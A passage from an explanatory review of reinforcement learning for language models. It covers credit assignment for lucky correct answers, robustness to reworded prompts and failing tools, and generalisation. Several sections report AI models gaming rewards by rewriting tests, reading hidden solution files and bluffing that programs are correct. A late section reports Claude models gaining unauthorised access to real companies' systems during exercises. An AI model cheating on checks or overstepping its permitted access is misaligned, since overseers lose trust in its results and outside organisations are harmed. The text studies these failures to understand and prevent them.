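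Reinforcement learning alone didn't produce this gain. The teacher supplied solutions that the model couldn't find, and both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had already found that supervised training on worked solutions extended what a model could solve. There were very few teacher solutions, so GRPO plausibly did much to spread the new methods to other problems. But the comparison with ordinary RLVR doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much came from the curriculum.

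The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, a Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. If a limit on output length cut its reasoning short, some of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit. The reported pass@1 scores are also inconsistent. After the curriculum, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.9% on MATH500 in one table and 46.1% in another.

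Even so, the gains at 256 attempts appeared in all five models and were largest on the difficult AIME problems. These gains are evidence against the view that the base model sets a fixed limit on what later training can achieve. For an unfamiliar task, though, this method requires a person or another model that can already write the first few solutions.

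## Correct answers reached by luck or by cheating

Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning supports it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is a counterfeit with the wrong weight, and the task is to identify it in as few weighings as possible. The model began by weighing the first two coins against the other two. That puts 3 grams against 8, so the scale would tip even if every coin were genuine, and the deductions that followed were worthless. The model's final answer of two weighings was still correct.

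A flawed positive is a rollout that reaches the correct answer through reasoning that does not support it. In reinforcement learning, it receives the same reward as a sound solution.

### Why luck matters most on hard tasks

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training also reinforces the useless weighing. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward.

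The harm depends on how many of the successes are lucky. Ye and colleagues write the success rate as

p = α + ε(1 − α)

where α is the share of rollouts with valid reasoning, which they assume always reaches the right answer, and ε is the chance that flawed reasoning reaches it by accident. Take ε to be 5%. On an easy task where half the rollouts are valid, fewer than 5% of the successes are lucky. On a hard task where only 2% are valid, the success rate is 6.9%, and 71% of the successes are lucky. In about 40% of groups of 16, the lucky rollouts are the only successes, so the update reinforces nothing but flawed reasoning, with the large advantage that GRPO gives to rare successes.

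In the paper that introduced CoT-Pass@K, Wen and colleagues proved that training still favours valid reasoning on average. But a model can also earn more reward by getting better at guessing, which raises ε and leaves α unchanged.

### Writing the ending again

If a rollout's reasoning supports its answer, a model that resumes the reasoning near the end should usually reach the same answer. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* with two 30-billion-parameter models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. On a set of mathematics problems, they kept the first 90% of each rollout's reasoning, had the model write new endings, and measured how often these were right. For short correct rollouts on hard problems, the rate was as low as 74%.

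Qian and colleagues go too far in concluding that training on such rollouts forces a model to learn from low-quality text. The reasoning still led to the right answer about three times in four, on problems that the models found hard, so most of it was probably useful. The decisive step may also come in the last 10%, in which case a new ending can fail even though the original answer wasn't a guess. The average could also come from a mixture of rollouts, most of them almost certain to succeed and a few close to guessing.

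GRPO also makes the opposite error of penalising good steps in wrong rollouts along with the bad ones. New endings generated for wrong rollouts often reached the right answer, so the model had been reasoning well until it made a mistake near the end.

In both directions, the shorter the rollout, the less its original result matched the results of the new endings. Developers who reward short answers to save compute therefore give the largest rewards to the correct rollouts least likely to succeed again.

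Qian and colleagues' remedy, double-rollout training, rewards each rollout according to how well its reasoning holds up:

1. The model makes 16 rollouts for each problem.
2. The program cuts each one off after 90% of its reasoning, and the model writes eight new endings.
3. The share of correct endings becomes the rollout's reward. A lucky guess with two correct endings gets 0.25, while a rollout with a wrong answer but six correct endings gets 0.75.
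4. GRPO calculates the advantages from these rewards.
5. If a rollout with a wrong answer gets a positive advantage, the program replaces its ending with one of the correct ones, so that training doesn't reinforce the slip.

With this method, Nemotron-3-Nano reached 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% for GRPO and 89.6% before either kind of training. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap between the methods is little more than one problem. Qwen3-30B reached 90.0% with this method and 89.0% with GRPO. Qian and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint from each run by its scores on the test problems themselves, which inflates every method's results. On programming, double-rollout training beat GRPO in three of four comparisons and trailed by 0.2 points in the other.

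Two further results suggest that the gain came from better credit assignment, not just extra sampling. GRPO with 128 rollouts per problem, as many as the new endings in the double-rollout method, reached only 91.9% on AIME 2026 and used far more compute. The gain on that test also vanished when the program kept 99% of the reasoning, because the kept text often contains the final answer and the new endings mostly repeat it. Keeping a quarter or less made the model worse, because the new endings then give information about how hard the problem is but very little about the particular rollout. When the program keeps 90%, the endings are short, and the method roughly doubles the compute needed for rollouts.

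### Flawed positives early and late in training

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, looked for flawed positives more directly, by having a language model check the reasoning in correct rollouts from three other models. The checker found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of those rollouts. Ye and colleagues, using Claude as the judge, found a similar share, 26%, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These figures depend on what the judge counts as a flaw, and Ding and colleagues found that many models are too strict and flag minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

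When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose, but the share of flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) stayed near 30%. When they scored flawed positives as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024. Their explanation is that rewarding flawed positives helps a weak model learn to reach right answers, since it rarely produces a fully sound solution, but preserves unreliable habits once the model can produce sound solutions.

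Their method, also called FAPO, makes the switch automatically. A sound solution earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. The mean reward is then the share of sound rollouts minus the share of wrong ones. A flawed positive therefore has a positive advantage as long as wrong rollouts outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage once sound rollouts are in the majority. Here are two groups of 16 rollouts, one from early in training and one from later:

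| Group | Advantage of a sound solution | Advantage of a flawed positive | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 12 wrong | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 10 sound, 4 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The judge is a small model trained to find errors, and it adds less than 20% to the training time. With Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.9% to 42.4% and lowered the share of flawed positives among correct answers from 15.5% to 7.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. Guessing is much easier when the options are given, and the training used only mathematics.

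Flawed positives may remain useful only briefly. When Ding and colleagues penalised them earlier in training the 7-billion-parameter model, once sound rollouts were half as common as wrong ones, the model scored 39.6%, compared with 36.8% under the standard penalty and 32.1% without any penalty. Ordinary training may also remove more flawed reasoning than their 30% figure suggests. Ye and colleagues found flaws in only 8% of correct test answers after GRPO, compared with 26% before training, though the two measurements may cover different problems.

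### Rewarding the steps

The main alternative is to reward intermediate steps, usually with a process reward model, a second network that scores each step. In principle, this rewards good steps in a failed rollout and avoids rewarding bad steps in a successful one. However, the model may learn to produce whatever the second network scores highly, even when the steps are wrong.

When Ye and colleagues added the average step score to the ordinary reward, the model learned to pad its solutions with wordy, repetitive steps, which raised the average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 47.3% across five mathematics tests, compared with 49.9% for plain GRPO, and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 23.6% to 15.7%. Ding and colleagues instead rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, and their model learned to write down only the steps it was very likely to get right. Progress was quick at first and then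 stalled.

Ye and colleagues' own method, PROF, uses step scores only to choose which rollouts to train on. The model generates more rollouts than training needs, and the program discards the correct ones with the lowest step scores. The checker alone sets the reward, so padding a solution gains much less. The best version reached 51.7% with the 7-billion-parameter model. The filter is crude, though. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct rollouts removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would have removed.

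Double-rollout training needs no second judge, because the original checker scores the new endings. An earlier method, VinePPO, samples new endings after every reasoning step. This assigns credit more finely, but Qian and colleagues think it takes too much computation for the long reasoning of current models.

### When the success is an exploit

New endings expose a lucky guess because it rarely succeeds again, but they would not expose cheating that works every time. On a programming task, a model might rewrite the tests so that they always pass, or write code that works only for the test cases. Researchers call this reward hacking, and double-rollout training would give it the full reward.

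Laboratories often look for training tasks that a model usually fails. Since mid-2026, some writers on AI safety have argued that this selects for cheating, because if honest attempts almost never succeed, exploits may make up a large share of the rollouts that training reinforces. They propose using easier tasks, which the model solves perhaps once in four attempts.

Faulty tasks make the problem worse. The blog post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (1a3orn, 2026) gives two examples from test sets that experts had reviewed. About a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, contained an error. OpenAI audited part of the programming test SWE-bench Verified and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features their descriptions never mentioned.

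A model that doesn't cheat usually fails faulty tasks, so a developer who selects for difficulty will collect them. If 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and another 100 are sound but very hard, faulty tasks make up 5% of the whole set but a third of the tasks that look very hard. Keeping only tasks that the model occasionally solves doesn't reliably remove the faulty ones, because those successes may be exploits.

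1a3orn also suggests a less direct route from hard tasks to cheating, based on Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to the concept of desperation. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, this activity rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. Strengthening it artificially made cheating more common, and strengthening a pattern for calm made it less common. (The experiments don't show whether the model feels anything.)

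According to 1a3orn, long rollouts on hard tasks probably contain this activity even when they end in an honest success. Training would then reinforce it along with everything else in the rollout, and the model might cheat more later even if the checker had caught every exploit. An experiment that 1a3orn describes gives some support for the last step. Researchers told a model that it could write special code for faulty tests, removed every solution that did so, and trained on the rest. The model still cheated far more than before. But that experiment didn't vary the difficulty of the tasks, and Anthropic studied a model after training. Nobody has shown that hard training tasks strengthen the desperation pattern, and 1a3orn presents the idea as a guess.

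### Experiments that vary the difficulty

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models that had finished training, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug in the game, and in most cases cheating became more common as the puzzles became harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, found that models cheated less on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and attributes this to the exploit being harder to carry out on the harder set.

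To test the hypothesis about training, researchers have to vary the difficulty of the training tasks or the model's success rate on them. A few have done so, with models of at most 4 billion parameters. They measured cheating only on the kind of task used in training, so no one has tested the broader claim that hard training tasks make a model more likely to cheat on unrelated work.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a small model ended up cheating in every training run when it initially solved 20% of the programming problems, and in 60% of runs when it initially solved 49%.

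In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their programs. With medium and hard problems, both models learned to cheat. With easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer, still learned to cheat.

Easier problems could differ from hard ones in other ways, so Wu and Tang also ran a test with a fixed set of problems. They limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update, from 50 down to 10. Both models began to cheat sooner when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that a shortage of reward from honest solutions, whatever its cause, pushes a model towards cheating when an exploit is available.

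Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when that push wins. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns a payment b, even if the program has a bug, because tests can't prove that a program is right. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails, which it manages with probability p. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff with a certain payment, while an honest attempt earns p × r on average. In any group of rollouts that contains both, GRPO therefore favours honesty only if

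p × r > b

If p is 0.7 and a bluff pays 1, a valid counterexample has to pay more than 1.43. (Bottman and Oblomkov leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would shift this threshold.)

They tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where answering "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward. No run that started above the threshold ended in wholesale bluffing, but most runs that started well below it did. In runs that started just below it, the model stayed honest if practice raised p before the model stopped making honest attempts.

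In the same work, Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the effect of the success rate itself. On one set of logic puzzles, a model started with p = 0.66, just below the threshold. In three runs, its share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15% and ended no higher than 47%. They then started again from the original model, but first trained it with a reward only for valid proofs, which raised p to 0.77. With the same puzzles and rewards as before, this model started above the threshold and stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The extra training also changed the model in other ways, but the result supports raising the success rate before exposing a model to a reward it can exploit.

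Increasing the reward for honest attempts also works, up to a point. When p × r was three times b, two programming models began to label about half of the correct programs as buggy.

The rule also suggests that making tasks easier has a limited effect. If an exploit always works and earns the full reward, b equals r, so p × r can't exceed b however easy the task is. Easier tasks then weaken the incentive to cheat but don't reverse it, which may be why some runs ended in cheating even on the easier problems. To reverse it, developers have to make the exploit fail or earn less reward.

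## Reworded tasks, altered tools and unfamiliar environments

The cheating experiments tested models on the kind of task they had trained on. In use, models also encounter questions full of typing errors, tools that break, and situations unlike any training task. The size of the effect on their behaviour depends heavily on the kind of change and on the model.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

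In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested milder changes than replacing every name in a planning task with a random string. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in ways meant to leave the right answers unchanged. In a sample they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models they tested lost.

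| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests. They therefore overstate the effect of a typical change, and they include some chance variation because each model answered each version only once.

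Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones, which holds for typing errors but not for padding. Typing errors lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, while padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. The small losses from paraphrasing may understate the models' sensitivity to rewording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer.

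Some changes have a larger effect in combination. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, certain pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even one swap between two closely matched models counts as a new ranking.

An average drop can hide how often individual answers change, because some wrong answers become right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

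total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version and another in only half of the versions. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance across versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125, so two thirds of the total variance comes from the wording. The measured share was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial models. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance in sampling.

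Written reasoning helped accuracy much more than it helped robustness. Typing errors, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it reasoned first. GPT-5, acting as judge, also rated the reasoning worse after these changes, and answers tended to be more accurate when the reasoning was rated higher. A misread word can cause errors in every later step, so reasoning may help only if the model has understood the question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review, had also found that reasoning models were often no more robust than others.

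Typing errors are common in pretraining text, so a model's failures on inputs that contain them suggest that it is too sensitive to familiar details.

### Tools that mislead or fail

Agents also depend on the tools they use. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 models on 199 short tasks that require choosing a tool and filling in its parameters. All but one of the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the exception was OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers applied 22 kinds of change, each based on a documented fault in real agent software or on published research, and sorted them into four groups:

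- **Wording:** typing errors in the request, or rephrased descriptions of the tools.
- **Available tools:** a second tool with the same name as the right one, or one with a similar function.
- **Misleading labels:** names and descriptions that give a false impression of a tool's cost or speed.
- **Failures:** the first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout or a rejected login.

Changes in wording lowered every model's score by less than 5 percentage points. Extra tools typically lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, tool failures by about 30 and misleading labels by about 40. A common mistake was to pick a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost.

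Larger models did better on the original tasks but not on the hardest altered versions. In LoopTool, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy on the original tasks rose from 71.4% with 8 billion parameters to 77.9% with 32 billion. With misleading labels, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one (27.0% against 28.5%), as it did after a tool failure (38.3% against 41.8%). It is unknown whether this holds for the much larger models of late 2026.

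The scoring for failures is debatable. After an error, a model gets credit only if its next call uses the right tool correctly. A model that tells the user the tool has failed gets no credit, although this would be sensible after a rejected login. Every task in this group had an error, so the 30-point loss applies only when a tool fails, and the loss in everyday use would be much smaller.

### Training on randomised tools

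Robotics researchers often handle such problems with domain randomisation, a standard method in which they train a robot in simulations with many different textures, weights and amounts of friction, so that the real world is less likely to fall outside what it has practised. Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to tools. They took an existing GRPO recipe for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and replaced its roughly 4,000 training tasks with altered ones, which covered the first three groups of changes but not tool failures.

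The table compares the accuracy of this model and three others of the same size, calculated from the drops that Zhou and colleagues report. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Original tasks | Extra tools | Misleading labels | Tool failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, original tasks | 63.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
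| Reinforcement learning, randomised tasks | 64.3 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Randomised training improved accuracy by about 12 points when labels were misleading and did not change it when extra tools were present. It also helped the model recover from failures, although it had never practised this, and closed about 27% of the gap between accuracy with and without failures. A version trained on a mixture of original and altered tasks did about as well.

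After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gave up after an error in 380 cases and made a wrong call in 428. After randomised training, it gave up about 240 times and made about 460 wrong calls. The whole gain therefore came from giving up less often, which supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the training transferred because the model had become more persistent.

Persistence is useful after a timeout but could be harmful if the error means the agent lacks permission, and the test doesn't measure that.

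Reinforcement learning on the original tasks seems to have made recovery slightly worse than it was before any tool training. Recovery also fell in the other two models for which Zhou and colleagues report before-and-after results, from 36.8% to 32.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 34.4% to 33.2% in Llama 3.2 3B, while both models gained more than 10 points on the original tasks. The losses are modest, and 199 tasks leave considerable uncertainty, but recovery fell in all three models.

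### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests a much larger change. It consists of simple turn-based games that come without rules or a stated goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The gap has since closed for the strongest models. The table gives some scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, along with those on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that don't involve exploration.

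| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

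Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small came within about two points of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but solved almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. A model that is good at unfamiliar puzzles evidently can't always explore an unfamiliar environment. Several other small or open models also score below 10%.

The comparison with people uses results from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which is a fairly demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

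Astra turned each game into a compact notation that recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Once a frontier model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. This is good evidence that such a model can plan in an unfamiliar environment.

Astra's score depended greatly on the software around the model. Its best score was 99.9% when the software kept the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%, and the run cost more. Much of the difficulty was in remembering what it had learned, so the lower score alone could understate Astra's ability to learn the games.

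ARC Prize doesn't claim these scores amount to general intelligence, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Some of the games are public, so developers could train models on similar ones. A model may therefore be familiar with the type of game even if it hasn't seen the specific games used for scoring.

### Why training leaves behaviour on new inputs open

Suppose an agent's tools never fail during training. A policy that retries after an error would then earn the same reward as one that gives up, but the two would behave differently once a tool failed.

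The training objective shows why this happens:

average reward = Σ D(x) × r(x)

The sum runs over all possible tasks. D(x) is how often task x appears in training, and r(x) is the average reward that the policy earns on it. If a task never appears, D(x) is zero and the policy's behaviour on it doesn't affect the total. Reinforcement learning can still change that behaviour, because all tasks share the same parameters, but the reward does nothing to ensure that the change is good.

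Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies a related problem, in which several actions are equally good even on the training tasks. Small changes in reward produce only small changes in the value of each action. If no reward changes by more than ε, no value changes by more than

ε / (1 − γ)

where γ is a number below 1 that determines how much later rewards count. But a small change in value can completely change which action is best. If two solutions each earn 1 and a developer adds a bonus of 0.001 for the shorter one, the best policy jumps from choosing either to always choosing the short one. With m equally good actions, a policy that chose among them at random would have to move a share (m − 1)/m of its probability, or 90% if there were ten.

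Xu uses this to explain several familiar failures. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution, and a response that ignores the user's formatting instructions gets the same reward as one that follows them. A small extra reward can then lead the model to learn the behaviour the developer wants, though a small flaw in the reward can also lead it to learn the unwanted one.

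One remedy is entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where τ is the strength of that reward. With τ = 0.1, the bonus of 0.001 raises the probability of the short solution only from 50% to 50.25%. But the policy also sometimes chooses badly. If one of two actions is worse by 0.1, the policy still takes it 27% of the time.

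Xu's theorem is about the best possible policy for a given reward. A real training run starts from a particular model, takes small steps and usually stops before reaching the best policy, so the policy it produces may not change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. Xu also suggests that the theorem explains why small changes to a prompt can cause sudden changes in behaviour. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it varies the reward and not the input. It is still relevant to new inputs because it shows that a very small difference may determine which of several equally rewarded policies is chosen.

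### A model with two policies

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that makes this choice easy to observe. An earlier version of the paper, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026.

They took school science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Google's Gemma 3 1B two policies, which they named Alice and Bob:

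| Policy | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |

The model began each answer with one of the two names, so the researchers could tell which policy it was following. After fine-tuning, it used each name about half the time.

Next, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model soon answered almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, but accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the knowledge to answer them. When they trained it on B instead, it answered mostly as Bob and accuracy on A collapsed.

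The researchers also analysed an idealised version in which the policies stay fixed and training changes only their shares. Each policy i has a share wᵢ, an average training reward rᵢ and a score that determines its share. Training changes the score at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture)

The shares of policies that earn less than the best therefore fall towards zero. Under the same formula, when policies tie for best, the most common one gains on the others. Suppose three policies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first two always succeed in training while the third always fails. The average reward is 0.8, so the scores change at rates of +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16, and the first policy gains on the second. If these two behave differently on new tasks, the model's behaviour there will increasingly follow the first, which was more common at the start.

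The same pattern appeared in several variations, including one with a model of 27 billion parameters. One variation used reading comprehension and science questions as the two kinds of task, with no artificial labels. Another had six labels and 20 policies, each answering under three labels and refusing under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model scored about 60% under those labels and zero under B, C and E.

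A further variation suggests that regular retraining might not solve the problem. The researchers labelled questions with years and taught the model three policies, which refused all questions labelled after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. Training on 2025 questions shifted the model to the 2025 policy, and training on 2026 questions then shifted it to the 2026 policy. Each update fixed the latest year, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

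Barzdukas and colleagues planted all these failures. In the year experiment, no policy answered questions from 2027, so the idealised model had no better policy to select. An ordinary model might well contain a policy that answers every question, and reinforcement learning on A would reward that policy as much as it rewards Alice. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof. It shows that a model can improve in training while getting worse elsewhere, without losing any knowledge, but it does not show how often this happens when the failure isn't planted.

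### Where reinforcement learning generalises better

Despite these problems, reinforcement learning has often done better than supervised fine-tuning on new inputs. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) summarises several comparisons. In 2025, Chu and colleagues found that supervised models tended to memorise an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, while models trained by reinforcement learning did better on new versions. Other researchers found that reinforcement learning also did better on unfamiliar medical questions (by 8 percentage points), on types of document absent from training, and in translation involving languages absent from training.

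Reinforcement learning's advantage also extends to new combinations of familiar parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) attributes this to supervised models copying combinations that were common in training, a habit that reinforcement learning avoids. In robotics, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested models on unfamiliar objects and starting positions. Models with only supervised training on real examples did much worse under both changes. Adding simulated examples helped, and reinforcement learning in simulation led to the smallest drops in performance.

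Many comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised training use different data for each, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the data caused a difference in results. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used both methods to train the same two Qwen base models on identical data. The models trained by reinforcement learning did well across mathematics, science and common-sense questions, while the supervised ones sometimes lost general abilities.

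After a tool failure, the original model succeeded 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 32%, and supervised training lowered it to 2%. The supervised model did worse because it had almost lost an ability that reinforcement learning mostly preserved, not because it had failed to learn a new one. With misleading labels, where the original model was already weak, the two methods were only about three points apart.

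*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026; SFT is supervised fine-tuning) argues that many comparisons in the wider literature measured whether a model kept its abilities rather than whether it gained new ones. It also points out that some relied on short supervised training, examples of uneven quality or weak base models.

The choice of training examples can matter more than the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text and traced much of reinforcement learning's advantage in generalization to the difficulty of the training data. When the researchers removed the hard examples before training, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

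This evidence is compatible with Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses behaviour it already has, so it tends to preserve broad abilities from pretraining. But if the behaviour it favours fails outside the training tasks, it makes that failure more common. Whether reinforcement learning helps also depends on the measure. Plyusov and colleagues found that training can raise pass@1 on unfamiliar tasks while lowering pass@256.

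### When a simulated exercise was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

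In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed the tool results from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

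Part of this difference may come from asking the question directly, which nobody did during the incident. But the model had explicitly described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so it was not merely ignoring the issue. Earlier events in the run seem to have influenced how the model interpreted each new piece of evidence.

Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with changes. At one decision point, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued at about the same rate. This resembles the four-in-a-row and button experiments, in which models wrote down relevant information without acting on it. The model abandoned its original route in every run only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in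 22% of runs.

A reminder to stay within the assigned task also worked best when it was recent. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its turn, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its error, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

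These incidents show that a model can recognise evidence in isolation and still fail to use it during a long task, particularly when the evidence contradicts its instructions. They are much weaker evidence about the cause. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also cautioned at the time that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

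The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain more than the models, because one outside supplier had built all four exercises. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they discounted the evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that involved no such error, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after British government testers had deliberately given it internet access.

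Reinforcement learning could have contributed, though this is only a hypothesis. If every training exercise was simulated, a model that always assumed a simulation would have received as much reward as one that checked and stopped when a target was real. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. Similar biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning rollouts, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding training tasks designed to improve the model's conduct made such reasoning less common. Anthropic did not compare Mythos 5 with a version that had skipped reinforcement learning, which would have been a more direct test.

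In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying that the environment was fake. They were right, so the results can't show how often the models would mistake a real system for a fake one.

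## Questions that cannot be answered as asked

The instructions in those cybersecurity exercises contained a false premise, that the models had no internet access. Ordinary questions can also contain a false premise, contain premises that contradict each other, or leave out a necessary one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model can't determine the dose without the weight, so it should ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it.

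### What a guess is worth

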